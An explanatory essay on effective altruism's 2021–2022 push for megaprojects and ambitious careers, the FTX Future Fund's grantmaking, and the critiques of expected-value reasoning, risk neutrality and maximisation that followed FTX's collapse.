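# The 2022 push for ambition in effective altruism careers, and the critiques after FTX collapsed

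## Abundant money and the call for $100 million projects

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find and act on the ways of doing good that help most per unit of money or time. One of its oldest organisations is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. Benjamin Todd, who ran it in the period covered here, founded it with the philosopher William MacAskill. Some of the movement's early career advice was about earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. MacAskill made the case for it at a student event at MIT in 2012, where he and Todd's group met Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried became a trader and later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2022) recounted that he frequently told journalists he had gone into finance only because of earning to give.

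The movement had little money at first. In 2013 about a dozen people at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the EA community, worked in the basement of an Oxford estate agent, on starting salaries of £15,000. By 2022 the difficulty was how to spend the money. In *EA and the current funding situation*, posted on 10 May to the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, MacAskill (2022) put Bankman-Fried's net worth at an estimated $24 billion and said that Bankman-Fried intended to give away essentially all of it. The other big source was the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which by MacAskill's account already had potential assets of $14 billion two years earlier from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

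MacAskill estimated that a 5% real return on all this wealth would be about $2 billion a year. He guessed that the new FTX Future Fund might give away $300 million in 2022, still $1.2 billion less than the yearly return on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and his FTX colleague Gary Wang. He recommended "judicious ambition", meaning large-scale action with safeguards against the harm it could do.

Both co-founders of 80,000 Hours knew that these were paper fortunes and warned that they could fall in value, though their warnings did not concern fraud. Todd had written in July 2021 that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash or to a competitor, and MacAskill wrote that the total could shrink a lot, "especially if FTX crashes".

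### The argument for megaprojects

Todd's case started from his view that effective altruism's funding had grown faster than its membership. 80,000 Hours published his estimate in July 2021 that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement, a sum that had grown by 37% a year since 2015. They were giving away about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the total. The movement had perhaps 7,400 active members. Todd later said that his funding figures could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. He called the mismatch a funding overhang, meaning that donors have committed more money to a cause than its existing projects can use well.

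He illustrated the overhang with what he called semi-made-up numbers. Suppose EA donors pay the wages of 30% of the movement's members, at $100,000 each, and their capital yields 2% a year indefinitely. In 2015, with 2,500 members and $10 billion, wages would take $75 million of the $200 million annual income, leaving $125 million. In 2021, with 7,500 members and $50 billion, wages would take $225 million of $1 billion, leaving $775 million, about six times the 2015 surplus for three times the membership.

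In *Effective altruism needs more 'megaprojects'*, a Twitter thread of 5 August, Todd (2021) argued that most EA projects could effectively use up to about $10 million a year, but that the overhang meant the movement needed "megaprojects" able to use about $100 million. Todd remarked that the movement's largest organisations before 2015 were still among its largest, although the extra money ought to have made new kinds of project possible.

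He compared three megaprojects with ten medium-sized projects. At full size, the three would spend a total of $300 million a year and the ten would spend $100 million. He discounted the megaprojects for lower efficiency, by one third according to an AI-generated abstract of the thread, though that figure may be inaccurate. With that discount, if a dollar in a medium project does one unit of good, a dollar in a megaproject does two thirds of a unit. The megaprojects would then produce 200 million units a year, compared with 100 million for the medium projects. They would stay ahead even with a larger discount, as long as their dollars did more than a third as much good as those in medium projects.

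The comparison favours megaprojects only if good medium projects have run out, or if people who can lead a project are scarcer than money. The three megaprojects cost an extra $200 million a year. A donor who could spend that sum on twenty more medium projects of the same quality should do so, and would end up with 300 million units. Todd named leadership as the biggest bottleneck, followed by the need for more and better ideas.

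In October 2021 he returned to the theme at a conference in London, in a talk that 80,000 Hours published as *The growth of effective altruism*. He said the movement was spending about $400 million a year and needed to get above $1 billion. He cited Bankman-Fried, by then reportedly the richest person in the world under 30, as evidence that members could achieve very large things if they aimed for them. But he took back the term "funding overhang", which he had used himself, because it made raising money sound easy. Funders still had a high bar, meaning the lowest expected cost-effectiveness at which they would make a grant. In global health he put the bar near the level of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies bednets. The charity evaluator GiveWell rated the foundation 15 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households.

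The Forum's topic page *Ambition* dates the published talk to 11 November 2021 and its companion article, 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious*, to the following day. The article argued on expected-value grounds for careers with a small chance of a very large result. 80,000 Hours reposted it to the Forum on 28 February 2022, the same day the Future Fund announced its launch there. The repost received 15 points from readers' votes and no comments, while the launch announcement received 372 points and many questions about how to apply. This suggests that the prospect of funding did more to spread the message than the essay did.

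### Early objections

Critics began to respond within days of the August thread. Khorton, a Forum user, argued in *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable* that desk-based organisations have trouble spending $100 million. GiveWell had spent about $6 million in 2020, excluding the grants it passed on, and half of that went on salaries. An organisation that also spent half its budget on salaries, at $200,000 per employee, would need 250 people to reach $100 million. The Against Malaria Foundation, which buys a physical product, had spent $65 million in the same year. Yet 8 of the 13 charities started through Charity Entrepreneurship, an EA incubator, did only research or advocacy. Khorton advised would-be founders to learn skills that were rare in the movement, such as contract negotiation and supply-chain management.

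Todd agreed with most of this. He replied that founders should maximise cost-effectiveness multiplied by scale, and that a research group spending $10 million might well match a physical project spending $100 million, since research could be ten times as cost-effective. Other users disputed the premise, pointing out that nineteen American universities each had budgets above $1 billion and that the rating agency Standard & Poor's, mostly a desk business, had spent about $3.8 billion in 2020. Khorton conceded that some of the large research organisations they named were good counterexamples. The remaining argument was that EA organisations would grow more slowly, because they wanted staff who already understood EA thinking and there were only a few thousand such people, whereas a university or a rating agency has no comparable restriction on hiring.

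Another complaint was conceptual, that a budget measures a project's inputs and not its results. The Forum post *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects*, from January 2022, accepted this and agreed that achieving the same impact with a smaller budget would always be better. It still defended megaprojects, arguing that many things worth doing are expensive, that the movement's preference for efficiency had left them largely unexplored, and that people learn to run big projects by running them.

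A commenter under that post supplied a worked example with three invented projects:

- Alpha costs $100,000 and yields 1,000 units of impact, or $100 per unit.
- Beta costs $100 million and yields 200,000 units, or $500 per unit.
- Gamma costs $1 billion and yields 300,000 units, or about $3,333 per unit.

Each project is available once, but $200,000 of research will find a second one of any type. Leftover money can always buy units at $2,000 apiece. Suppose a movement with $2 billion funds Alpha and Beta and then pays for research to find one more project. It ends up with 1,151,800 units if it finds another Alpha and 1,300,850 if it finds another Beta (the commenter's own figure, 1,350,350, contains a slip that does not affect the conclusion). A second Beta is better, despite being less efficient, because it uses a thousand times as much money that would otherwise buy units at $2,000. Gamma,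 the largest of the three, is not worth funding because it is worse than the $2,000 option.

The example shows why scale can matter more than efficiency once money is plentiful. It also assumes that a second Beta is as easy to find as a second Alpha, which was in doubt. When a Forum user asked in August 2021 for ideas that could absorb $100 million, the suggestions included buying up American private prisons and replacing the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear policy grants, which the foundation was winding down. One reader judged the nuclear proposal the most ready to go. Another pointed out that the foundation had spread its $100 million over about five years, which made it a $20 million project.

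The word "megaproject" also caused problems, because researchers use it for dams, bridges and similar undertakings that cost $1 billion or more, and have written extensively about why these so often fail or overrun their budgets. One critic on the Forum preferred the Silicon Valley approach of starting many small ventures and rapidly growing the ones that work. Defenders replied that Todd's projects were much smaller, and that he meant projects that could grow to $100 million a year, not ones that started at that size. The first point is weak, because spending $100 million a year indefinitely has a present value of about $1.25 billion at an 8% discount rate. The second is stronger, and the critic accepted that most of the proposed ideas could start small.

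### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund built that second answer into its design. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) were particularly keen on "massively scalable" projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. The application form asked how much money a project could use each year at its maximum scale. Nick Beckstead ran the Fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, and other FTX and trading-firm colleagues also contributed. The Fund aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects through work in areas including AI safety, pandemics and institutions. The team planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could in principle manage $1 billion.

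The Future Fund's stated goal for its first year was to test ways of giving money away quickly. One was an open call, which anyone could apply to and which closed after three weeks, on 21 March. Another was regranting, in which outsiders recommend grants from a budget the funder assigns them. The Fund invited a first cohort of 21 regrantors, whose names it did not publish, and typically offered them budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars for about six months. Staff screened the recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with the Fund's charitable purpose. The Fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants.

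The Future Fund (2022) also gave people one week to submit project ideas, and offered $5,000 for each idea it liked enough to add to its website. One person suggested small EA offices in cities such as Boston and New York. A second person replied with "a more ambitious version", with offices in up to 100 towns and cities, and a further reply proposed founding an EA city. The fund awarded prizes to six entries.

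Four months after the launch, *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The amounts below are rounded, so they do not sum exactly to the total.

| Method | Grants and investments | Amount | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |
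| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |
| Total | 262 | $132 million | $504,000 |

Staff thus gave out more than half of the money in the most conventional way, by funding things they already knew about. The team had never expected this approach to scale massively. The largest grant it listed was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which would use the money to make its own grants. About $14 million went to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The team was most pleased with regranting. By then the programme had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets starting at $100,000, and staff usually approved their recommendations within 72 hours, but more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant.

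The Fund received over 1,700 applications to its open call and accepted 4% of them. MacAskill had already cited a rejection rate of over 95% as evidence that the funding bar remained high. That rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large majority of the applications had little to do with the Fund's aims, and the acceptance rate was much higher for those that clearly fit its priorities.

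The team had hoped the exercise would attract massively scalable projects, but it reported that this call had gone "worse than expected". Some applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars upfront, whereas the Fund wanted projects that could start small and grow once they had shown results. It named one clear example of the kind, the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship programme for talented high-school students. Few founders from outside the movement applied, though the team had hoped to attract them. A reader objected that three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job to work out a fundable plan, which is a fair reason not to read much into the result. Still, the result fits Todd's diagnosis that leaders and ideas were scarcer than money, since offering more money does little to produce either.

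### The collapse of FTX

The experiment ended before most of the projects had produced results. On 10 November 2022, as FTX failed, the Future Fund's leadership resigned together. Longterm Wiki's *FTX's 'Effective Altruism' Future Fund Team Resigns* summarises their statement, in which they expressed shock at the alleged misuse of customers' money and warned that the Fund might not honour grants it had already promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022) reported on 14 November that Bankman-Fried's $24 billion had "all but evaporated". The FTX Foundation, the Fund's parent, had given out $160 million by September, according to a Forbes figure in the Forum post *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*. Grantees still waiting for their money had few other sources of funding.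 Open Philanthropy offered to consider those whose work fell within its own areas, but it also paused most of its longtermist funding, which was meant to improve the long-run future. In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and the following March a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

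## The expected-value case for an ambitious career

In *Be more ambitious*, Todd based his career advice on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He asked readers to list the long-term paths open to them and imagine how much good each would do in its "upside scenario", meaning the best 5% or 10% of possible outcomes. Under the slogan "limit downsides, target upsides", he advised them to change or drop any path that might do serious harm to themselves or the world, then seriously consider the remaining path with the best upside scenario.

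Todd thought people were right to play it safe in their own lives, because each extra dollar or friend adds less than the one before. But when helping others, saving a second life is worth as much as saving the first, so a 10% chance of saving 200 lives beats a 90% chance of saving 10, by 20 expected lives to 9. He applied the same reasoning to donations. A 2% chance of $10 billion is worth $200 million on average, so someone who planned to give the money away would do about 20 times as much expected good by choosing it over a certain $10 million, even though most people would prefer the certain sum.

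He gave three further reasons. In research and entrepreneurship, a few people produce much of the total impact, so most of the expected value of entering either field comes from the small chance of becoming one of them. People who aim high also learn what they are capable of, and those who fail can usually switch to something else without losing much. Finally, he thought people trying to do good neglected long shots, because officials and charities lose more from a visible failure than they gain from a success. A nonprofit with a $100 million budget is harder to found than one with $10 million, but perhaps not ten times harder.

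Todd's model was Bankman-Fried, and he considered aiming high critical to Bankman-Fried's success. In a February 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bankman-Fried described his decisions in the same terms. Before founding FTX, he gave it a 20% chance of success, and he was the most optimistic person at his company. But he estimated that 20% of a leading exchange's income would still be about $400 million a year, and after heavy discounting he valued the attempt at perhaps $1 billion. He told students at Stanford that anyone with more than a 30% chance of reaching their target was almost certainly not being ambitious enough.

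### MacAskill on missed opportunities

MacAskill reached a similar conclusion in *EA and the current funding situation*. He wrote that a movement with a lot of money can fail by commission, such as by funding harmful projects, or by omission, when it never starts good ones, and he thought omission was more likely. Spending billions well takes hundreds or thousands of people, many of them doing management work that few enjoy. Even the Gates Foundation, which gave away more than any other foundation, was paying out less than half the return on its assets. People also become more cautious because they get blamed for projects that go badly but hardly ever for projects they never start. As an example, MacAskill asked whether anyone would have berated him for not giving his MIT talk on earning to give.

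MacAskill supported this with two simple calculations. In the first, a funder spends $200 on sending someone to an introductory retreat. If that has a 1 in 500,000 chance of producing a donor who gives $100 million, the expected donation is $200 and the retreat breaks even. He thought the real probability was orders of magnitude higher. In the second, a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each, and 99 achieve nothing. The other leads to a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the weakest grants the funder would otherwise make. Moving $100 million there gains the equivalent of $20 million, twice the $10 million spent on the search.

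The retreat still looks worthwhile without FTX. If just one of the movement's roughly 7,400 active members gives $100 million, and new members are as likely to do so as existing ones, the retreat pays for itself as long as it turns more than one in 68 attendees into an active member. MacAskill knew of several people unconnected to FTX who were on track to give hundreds of millions. The case for the grants is weaker. Todd estimated in 2023 that the funding bar had roughly doubled since the previous summer. A project 20% better than the old bar is 40% worse than the new one, so no funder should scale it up, and the $10 million spent finding it is wasted.

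Other figures in the essay depended almost entirely on FTX. MacAskill estimated that effective altruism had generated more than $30 billion for about $200 million, a return of 150 to 1. Bankman-Fried's and Wang's fortunes made up $29.9 billion of that, if he counted them in full. He thought that even people who doubted the movement could repeat FTX's success should put the ratio much higher than 10 to 1. That would require more than $2 billion from other donors, a sum he did not itemise. He also argued that a pledge to Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income, had turned out to be worth about $2 million, roughly 30 times an early estimate that some had called too optimistic. He assumed that Bankman-Fried would give away his whole fortune and other members would give nothing, so the same calculation without Bankman-Fried gives a value of zero.

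### When extra money does less good

Todd's calculations about lives and dollars look alike but need different assumptions. Saving 200 lives may well be 20 times as good as saving 10, but $10 billion does 1,000 times as much good as $10 million only if the last dollar does as much good as the first. Even if later dollars do less good, his gamble at 2% odds is worth taking as long as $10 billion does more than 50 times as much good as $10 million.

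Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bankman-Fried for 80,000 Hours, wrote in his introduction to the episode that a donor offered either a certain $1 billion or a 10% chance of $15 billion should gamble, and he called this approach "totally rational". Two weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Wiblin (2022) described that as somewhere between an oversimplification and an error in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*. He wrote that he would lean towards the certain $1 billion, because $15 billion would multiply funding for the niche causes Bankman-Fried favoured by two to five, and mediocre projects would get grants. He would still prefer a 10% chance of $15 million to a certain $1 million, because $15 million spread over several years would add less than 1% to the funding of the fields he wanted to support.

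For a rough estimate of when a donor should gamble, suppose the good done grows with the logarithm of all the money in a cause, so that each doubling adds the same amount of good. (Wiblin noted that 80,000 Hours' framework for comparing problems implies this if tractability is held constant.) A donor should then take the $15 billion gamble only if other donors have more than about $11 billion for the same cause, and the $15 million gamble only if they have more than about $11 million. Bankman-Fried had enough money for this limit to matter, but most people choosing a career never will.

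How fast returns fall is an empirical question, and one commenter disagreed with Wiblin's answer. The commenter estimated that the certain $1 billion is the better choice only if the extra $15 billion cuts the cost-effectiveness of the last dollar to about a third. The commenter doubted that it would fall that far, since Open Philanthropy's funding bar in global health had not moved drastically when its funds changed a great deal. Bankman-Fried thought at least $100 billion could be spent before good uses ran out. Wiblin agreed that the matter was not settled. The gamble is easier to defend in global health, where governments and charities already spend many billions, than in a small field such as AI safety.

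Even small donors have reason to be cautious if everyone makes the same bet. Wiblin pointed out that donors' businesses tend to do well or badly at the same time. If they all take risks that depend on the same economy, a recession can cut all their donations at once.

### Harm, failure and competition

These calculations all treat zero as the worst outcome, but both co-founders knew that real outcomes can be worse. Todd wrote that focusing on upsides works only when a project can do much more good than harm, and he recommended avoiding most other projects. MacAskill wrote that a company usually can do no worse than go bankrupt, whereas the harm from a project meant to do good is "basically unbounded". FTX did not fit this distinction, because it was a company that could also lose its customers' money.

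MacAskill explicitly left harm out of his retreat calculation, and including it changes the result. A 1 in 500,000 chance of recruiting someone who does $100 million of damage would cancel the expected benefit. The possibility of harm also weakens his statistical argument that past results probably understate the true average when a few huge successes dominate. That argument holds if all the extreme outcomes are good, but if rare disasters are also possible, a record that does not yet include one makes the average look better than it is.

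Small errors in the odds also matter. Todd's 10% chance of saving 200 lives is the worse option if the true chance is below 4.5%. He opened the essay with a survey in which more than 75% of top-division college basketball players expected to turn professional, although only 2% did. If a reader who estimated a 10% chance were as overconfident as those players, the true chance would be about 0.3%, and the reader would save about half a life on average instead of 20.

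Failure can also do lasting harm to a career. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed a large grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, with 561 who narrowly won one. A near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good within ten years. Those who stayed did better than the winners. Over the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. So Todd was right that people can learn from failure, but some of these scientists never applied again after missing a single grant.

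To show that long shots are neglected, Todd cited research on the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit that gives scientists five-year appointments and is lenient at their first review. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared its investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They estimated that an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The appointment also led to 35% more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower for citations than anything the scientist had published before.

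This is good evidence that tolerating failure leads to bolder research, with more hits and more misses, but weaker evidence for Todd's claim. The institute chose its scientists for their achievements, and Azoulay and colleagues could only adjust for this statistically. Its investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. The institute also kept funding anyone it dropped for another two years. This fits Todd's advice to limit downsides first, but few people attempting a long shot have such a safety net. Other funders also support some risky work. The NIH launched an award for high-risk research in 2007, according to the review *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, and now has a programme of such awards.

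Long shots also become less neglected as more people take the advice. Todd wrote that if thousands of readers tried projects with a 10% chance of success, hundreds would succeed. That is true of projects that don't compete with each other, but if twenty readers run for the same seat in Congress, at most one can win.

### The double-or-nothing bet

Bankman-Fried took expected value much further than Todd did. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about risk in an interview published as Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means choosing by expected value alone. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance that it all disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried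 accepted the hypothetical after asking to assume that the two Earths would not interact, since people might otherwise have settled the second one anyway. Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round multiplies expected value by 1.02, because a 51% chance of two Earths is worth 1.02 Earths.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if it is | Expected Earths |
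|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, expected value has risen by 22%, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about one in 840. Another round always raises expected value, so a risk-neutral player never stops and is virtually certain to lose everything. Investors often use a different rule, the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. At these odds, an investor following it would stake 2% of their money each round.

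### Did views on risk cause the collapse?

Todd argued in 2023 that common views on risk within effective altruism were not the problem. He knew of nobody else in the movement who would happily take a gamble like Cowen's. He thought the fraud probably had negative expected value even by Bankman-Fried's own standards, since it was likely to be discovered and do enormous damage, so he wanted to explain why Bankman-Fried had judged it so badly. He also considered it a serious breach of honesty whatever the odds. Todd put more weight on weak governance, ordinary human failings and a personality type he called "aggressive optimizing". He still believed that small actors who could not set back a whole field might be closer to risk-neutral than people acting for themselves.

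He was right that the double-or-nothing answer was unusual, but Bankman-Fried's attitude to money was closer to what others in the movement were saying. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin said that an even chance of turning $10 billion into $20 billion or nothing was "not so crazy" for an altruist, although that bet gains nothing on average even in dollars. The blog post *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022) quotes an EA Forum passage saying that altruists should be close to risk-neutral in the economic sense. Wiblin later said he had never believed that returns stayed constant at very large sums, but listeners could not have known that.

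One critic on the Forum argued that this reasoning removed a restraint on risk-taking that most growing companies have. Founders usually become more careful as they get richer, because they have more to lose. A founder who thinks every dollar does equal good may bet with $5 billion much as they would with $5 million. The critic added that Bankman-Fried seemed to treat zero as the worst possible result, as though bankruptcy would only end his donations.

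A hypothetical example illustrates the second point. A founder worth $10 billion has a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it all. The expected result is $12 billion, so a risk-neutral founder accepts. If bankruptcy would also cost customers $8 billion, the expected result falls to $8.8 billion and the founder should refuse. A correct calculation would have ruled out the bet, as Todd maintained, but people who have learned to think of failure as zero can easily overlook customers' losses.

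It is hard to tell how much this contributed to what happened at FTX. The critic guessed that without such ideas Bankman-Fried would have cashed out after his trading firm's early success, but also accepted that personality probably explained a lot. Risk neutrality is a plausible reason he kept making huge bets once he was rich, but it does not by itself explain why he deceived his customers.

### What 80,000 Hours changed

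80,000 Hours began by adding notes on 17 November 2022 above the interview and inside its copy of MacAskill's *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, stating that it no longer endorsed Bankman-Fried as a positive example. It did not change MacAskill's calculations, including the 150-to-1 return. It revised *Be more ambitious* more thoroughly.

| | 2022 Forum text | Revised page |
|---|---|---|
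| Bankman-Fried | The main example of aiming high | Gone, along with becoming a billionaire as a possible goal |
| Gambling with donations | A 2% chance of $10 billion is about 20 times better than a certain $10 million | A 20% chance of $20 million seems reasonable against a certain $2 million, but a 20% chance of $10 billion is not obviously better than $2 billion |
| Advice on impact | "maximise your impact" | "be ambitious about your impact" |
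| Harm to the world | Discussed after personal risks | Discussed first, with a warning against harmful careers even if the good seems to outweigh the harm |
| Reasons against aiming high | No separate list | Overestimated upsides, excuses for big risks, loss of motivation, corruption by power |

80,000 Hours now accepts that altruistic money has diminishing returns, and that donors whose bets rise and fall together should be more careful. But its new pair of gambles illustrates this poorly, because the gamble with millions doubles the donor's money on average, while the gamble with billions only breaks even. Even a slightly cautious donor would turn down a break-even gamble at any scale.

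The revised version keeps the four reasons for ambition, the calculation about lives and the Howard Hughes study. It still concludes that aiming a little too high is better than aiming too low, but now on the condition that readers have limited the downsides. It also adds a warning that people who succeed in areas such as finance and politics may be corrupted by their influence. 80,000 Hours advises them to set up safeguards but doesn't specify any.

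## Critiques of grandiosity, maximising and easy money

Other critics worried less about the calculations behind the push for ambition than about the people it would attract and how it would change them. They made three criticisms that people often conflate. The first is that easy money attracts people who fake commitment to get it. The second is that people with a mission to save the world feel flattered by it, so they stop questioning their own plans. The third is that maximising a single goal weakens ordinary moral limits such as honesty. Much of this criticism came from inside the movement, some of it months before FTX collapsed.

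### Easy money and fake commitment

In *The Vultures Are Circling* (April 2022), the Forum user CitizenTen warned that people online were telling each other they only had to pretend to care about a cause to get a grant. CitizenTen knew of 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary, and had heard of Discord groups that discussed how to game applications. When a reader asked for evidence, CitizenTen admitted that it was hearsay and anecdote, and that the behaviour was not yet common. CitizenTen also opposed the obvious remedies, arguing that stricter funding would make EA as timid as other institutions and that tests of loyalty to EA views would damage its thinking.

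The same month, Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, described a problem that can arise without anyone lying. In his example, a first-year student reads a free book about EA and learns that organisations will pay for their time, flights and retreats if they start a group promoting longtermism, which focuses on the long-run future. The student then has little reason to look for flaws in longtermism. Rosenfeld had met several organisers who were unconvinced by it but followed the money anyway. He still thought most of the spending was worthwhile, but noted that people who took EA money might find it harder to criticise how EA spent it.

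In May, Ben Kuhn argued that grifters could take over the movement. If they took half of all grants and did nothing else, the movement would lose only half its effectiveness. But grifters put all their effort into gaining money and power, so they rise faster than people who focus on the work. They prefer colleagues who won't expose them, and they distort the information that reaches funders. Honest people find this unpleasant and leave. Kuhn thought that without countermeasures the share of grift would approach 100%. He based this mostly on how large companies decay, and his evidence from EA was thin: second-hand remarks, one grantee who admitted that their project barely fitted the donor's aims, and one case in which the movement had expelled a grifter.

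Commenters replied that funders want to see results before they give more, and that funders had turned down many committed applicants. One commenter thought grift might reach 25% of spending but would not go much further, because too many people were checking on each other. But checking results works less well for the long shots that the push for ambition encouraged. A funder who expects most bold projects to fail can tell little from a failure about whether the grantee was dishonest, incompetent or unlucky.

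Oliver Habryka, who ran the organisation Lightcone, gave a more general warning about deception in *On funding, trust relationships, and scaling our community* (Habryka, 2022), a memo he wrote for a private conference. It appeared in two comments under MacAskill's essay on funding. He thought that within five years, many EA leaders might each have someone working full-time on how to get money, power or status out of them. Newcomers would arrive faster than the movement could pass on its culture, and nobody would know whom to trust. He later added that he had seen people who cared about honesty lower their standards after joining groups that valued it less. He also worried that he had started asking which plans could absorb all the money instead of which were most likely to work, a direct result of the call for megaprojects.

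One response was to go back to frugality. In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill called living on rice and beans a costly signal, one that is easier for committed people to send. But frugality put some people off. One commenter under Rosenfeld's post had taken EA's reluctance to pay for worthwhile retreats and salaries as a sign that members were not serious. Another, who did hiring, said candidates asked why the pay was so low for such important work more often than they asked why it was so high.

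Frugality also failed as a signal in the most important case, Bankman-Fried's. MacAskill praised him for driving a Toyota Corolla, and 80,000 Hours presented him as frugal in its interview. After the collapse, Wiblin said he had believed what he read in the press, and that Bankman-Fried had not corrected him. A billionaire can easily drive a cheap car for show, whereas giving away most of a modest salary is a real sacrifice.

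None of these warnings predicted the fraud. They were mostly about applicants deceiving donors, and Habryka's memo had listed "Sam" among the benefactors who would be on guard against people misusing their money. Bankman-Fried, himself a donor, deceived his customers. In *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), MacAskill wrote that FTX's leaders had more likely than not used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

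Rosenfeld's point about criticism came closer. Todd later wrote that people seemed to find it hard to criticise FTX because it was part of their social group and speaking up might affect their careers. There had been reason to ask questions. *How could we have avoided this*, a Forum post written soon after the collapse, noted that about half of Alameda's staff had once left at the same time. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) remembered not wanting to insult Bankman-Fried even after the crash, in case he became powerful again.

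### Maximising and moral limits

Ten weeks before FTX went bankrupt, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy criticised maximisation, one of the movement's central ideas. *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky, 2022) argued that maximising something means sacrificing everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. EA members were trying to maximise "the good", which they could not define or measure. They even disagreed about whether a future with more people would be better or worse.

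Karnofsky's main example was honesty. Many members leaned towards utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on total wellbeing, and it is unclear whether utilitarianism favours keeping a promise when breaking it seems to do more good. Karnofsky thought that if 80% of the movement's utilitarians decided that it favours honesty and 20% decided that it doesn't, the 20% would be enough to make the community unusually dishonest. Because honesty works best when it is common, their behaviour might also weaken the case for honesty for everyone else.

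A commenter used the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain the danger. Someone who believes that murder is always wrong can justify a killing only by convincing themselves that it isn't murder, while a utilitarian can justify almost anything by overestimating the benefits. Another commenter quoted the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who accepted that it may be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly. Critics call the crude version of this thinking naive maximising, which means pursuing one estimate of the good while ignoring ordinary moral rules, side effects and the chance of being wrong.

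In *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, Mounk tells a story about a prominent effective altruist who borrowed a classmate's toaster at Oxford, let it go mouldy, and explained that he had "run the numbers" and could do more good by working on his thesis. Mounk doesn't know whether the story is true, so it illustrates the critique but isn't evidence for it.

Karnofsky himself thought EA mostly avoided these dangers, because its members were reasonable people who took a useful job, gave to charity and otherwise lived normally. Two weeks later David Manheim (2022), in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, replied that EA doesn't require maximising, and that a maximising attitude was already causing substantial damage. In the most popular reply to Karnofsky's post, by contrast, a reader argued that members felt more pressure towards moderation than away from it, because they wanted to be liked,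 had grown up with ordinary morality, didn't want to embarrass the movement, and had reason to hedge when they were uncertain about what is good.

That reply is convincing about typical members, but one extreme member with a lot of power can do enormous harm. In *Byrne Hobart and Dwarkesh Patel on hardcore believers*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls the writer Byrne Hobart's observation that many belief systems limit the influence of their most hardcore believers. In Christianity, for instance, they can become monks. The push for ambition did nearly the opposite by encouraging the most committed people to seek great wealth and influence.

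Karnofsky's warning fits what happened better than any other made before the collapse, because it explains how someone who sincerely wants to do good might come to break basic rules. But he misjudged the state of the movement, and later said he would make the reassuring part of his warning less reassuring. He also had some concerns about Bankman-Fried, but considered them largely not his responsibility. The fit between his warning and what happened doesn't prove that maximising caused the fraud, since people with no interest in moral philosophy also steal from customers.

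### Todd's lessons about character

Todd had thought of dangerous people in EA as a theoretical worry, but in 2023 he concluded that the movement should act as if they made up more than 1% of its members. By dangerous he meant people who could do ambitious things but were reckless, deceptive or deluded about themselves. The Future Fund had about 100 regrantors. At a rate of 1%, a random group of that size has a 63% chance of including at least one dangerous person.

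He still thought the typical member of EA was probably more trustworthy than average, but he argued that nobody should be trusted merely for being in EA, because the exceptions were hard to spot. He advised people to apply more scrutiny to those on their own side who seemed to be doing unusually well. He admitted he had done the opposite. FTX's apparent success had made him more favourable to its fast, chaotic and extremely ambitious style of management, and he now reversed that change of view. Karnofsky had also become less cautious, partly because people linked to FTX seemed to be succeeding that way.

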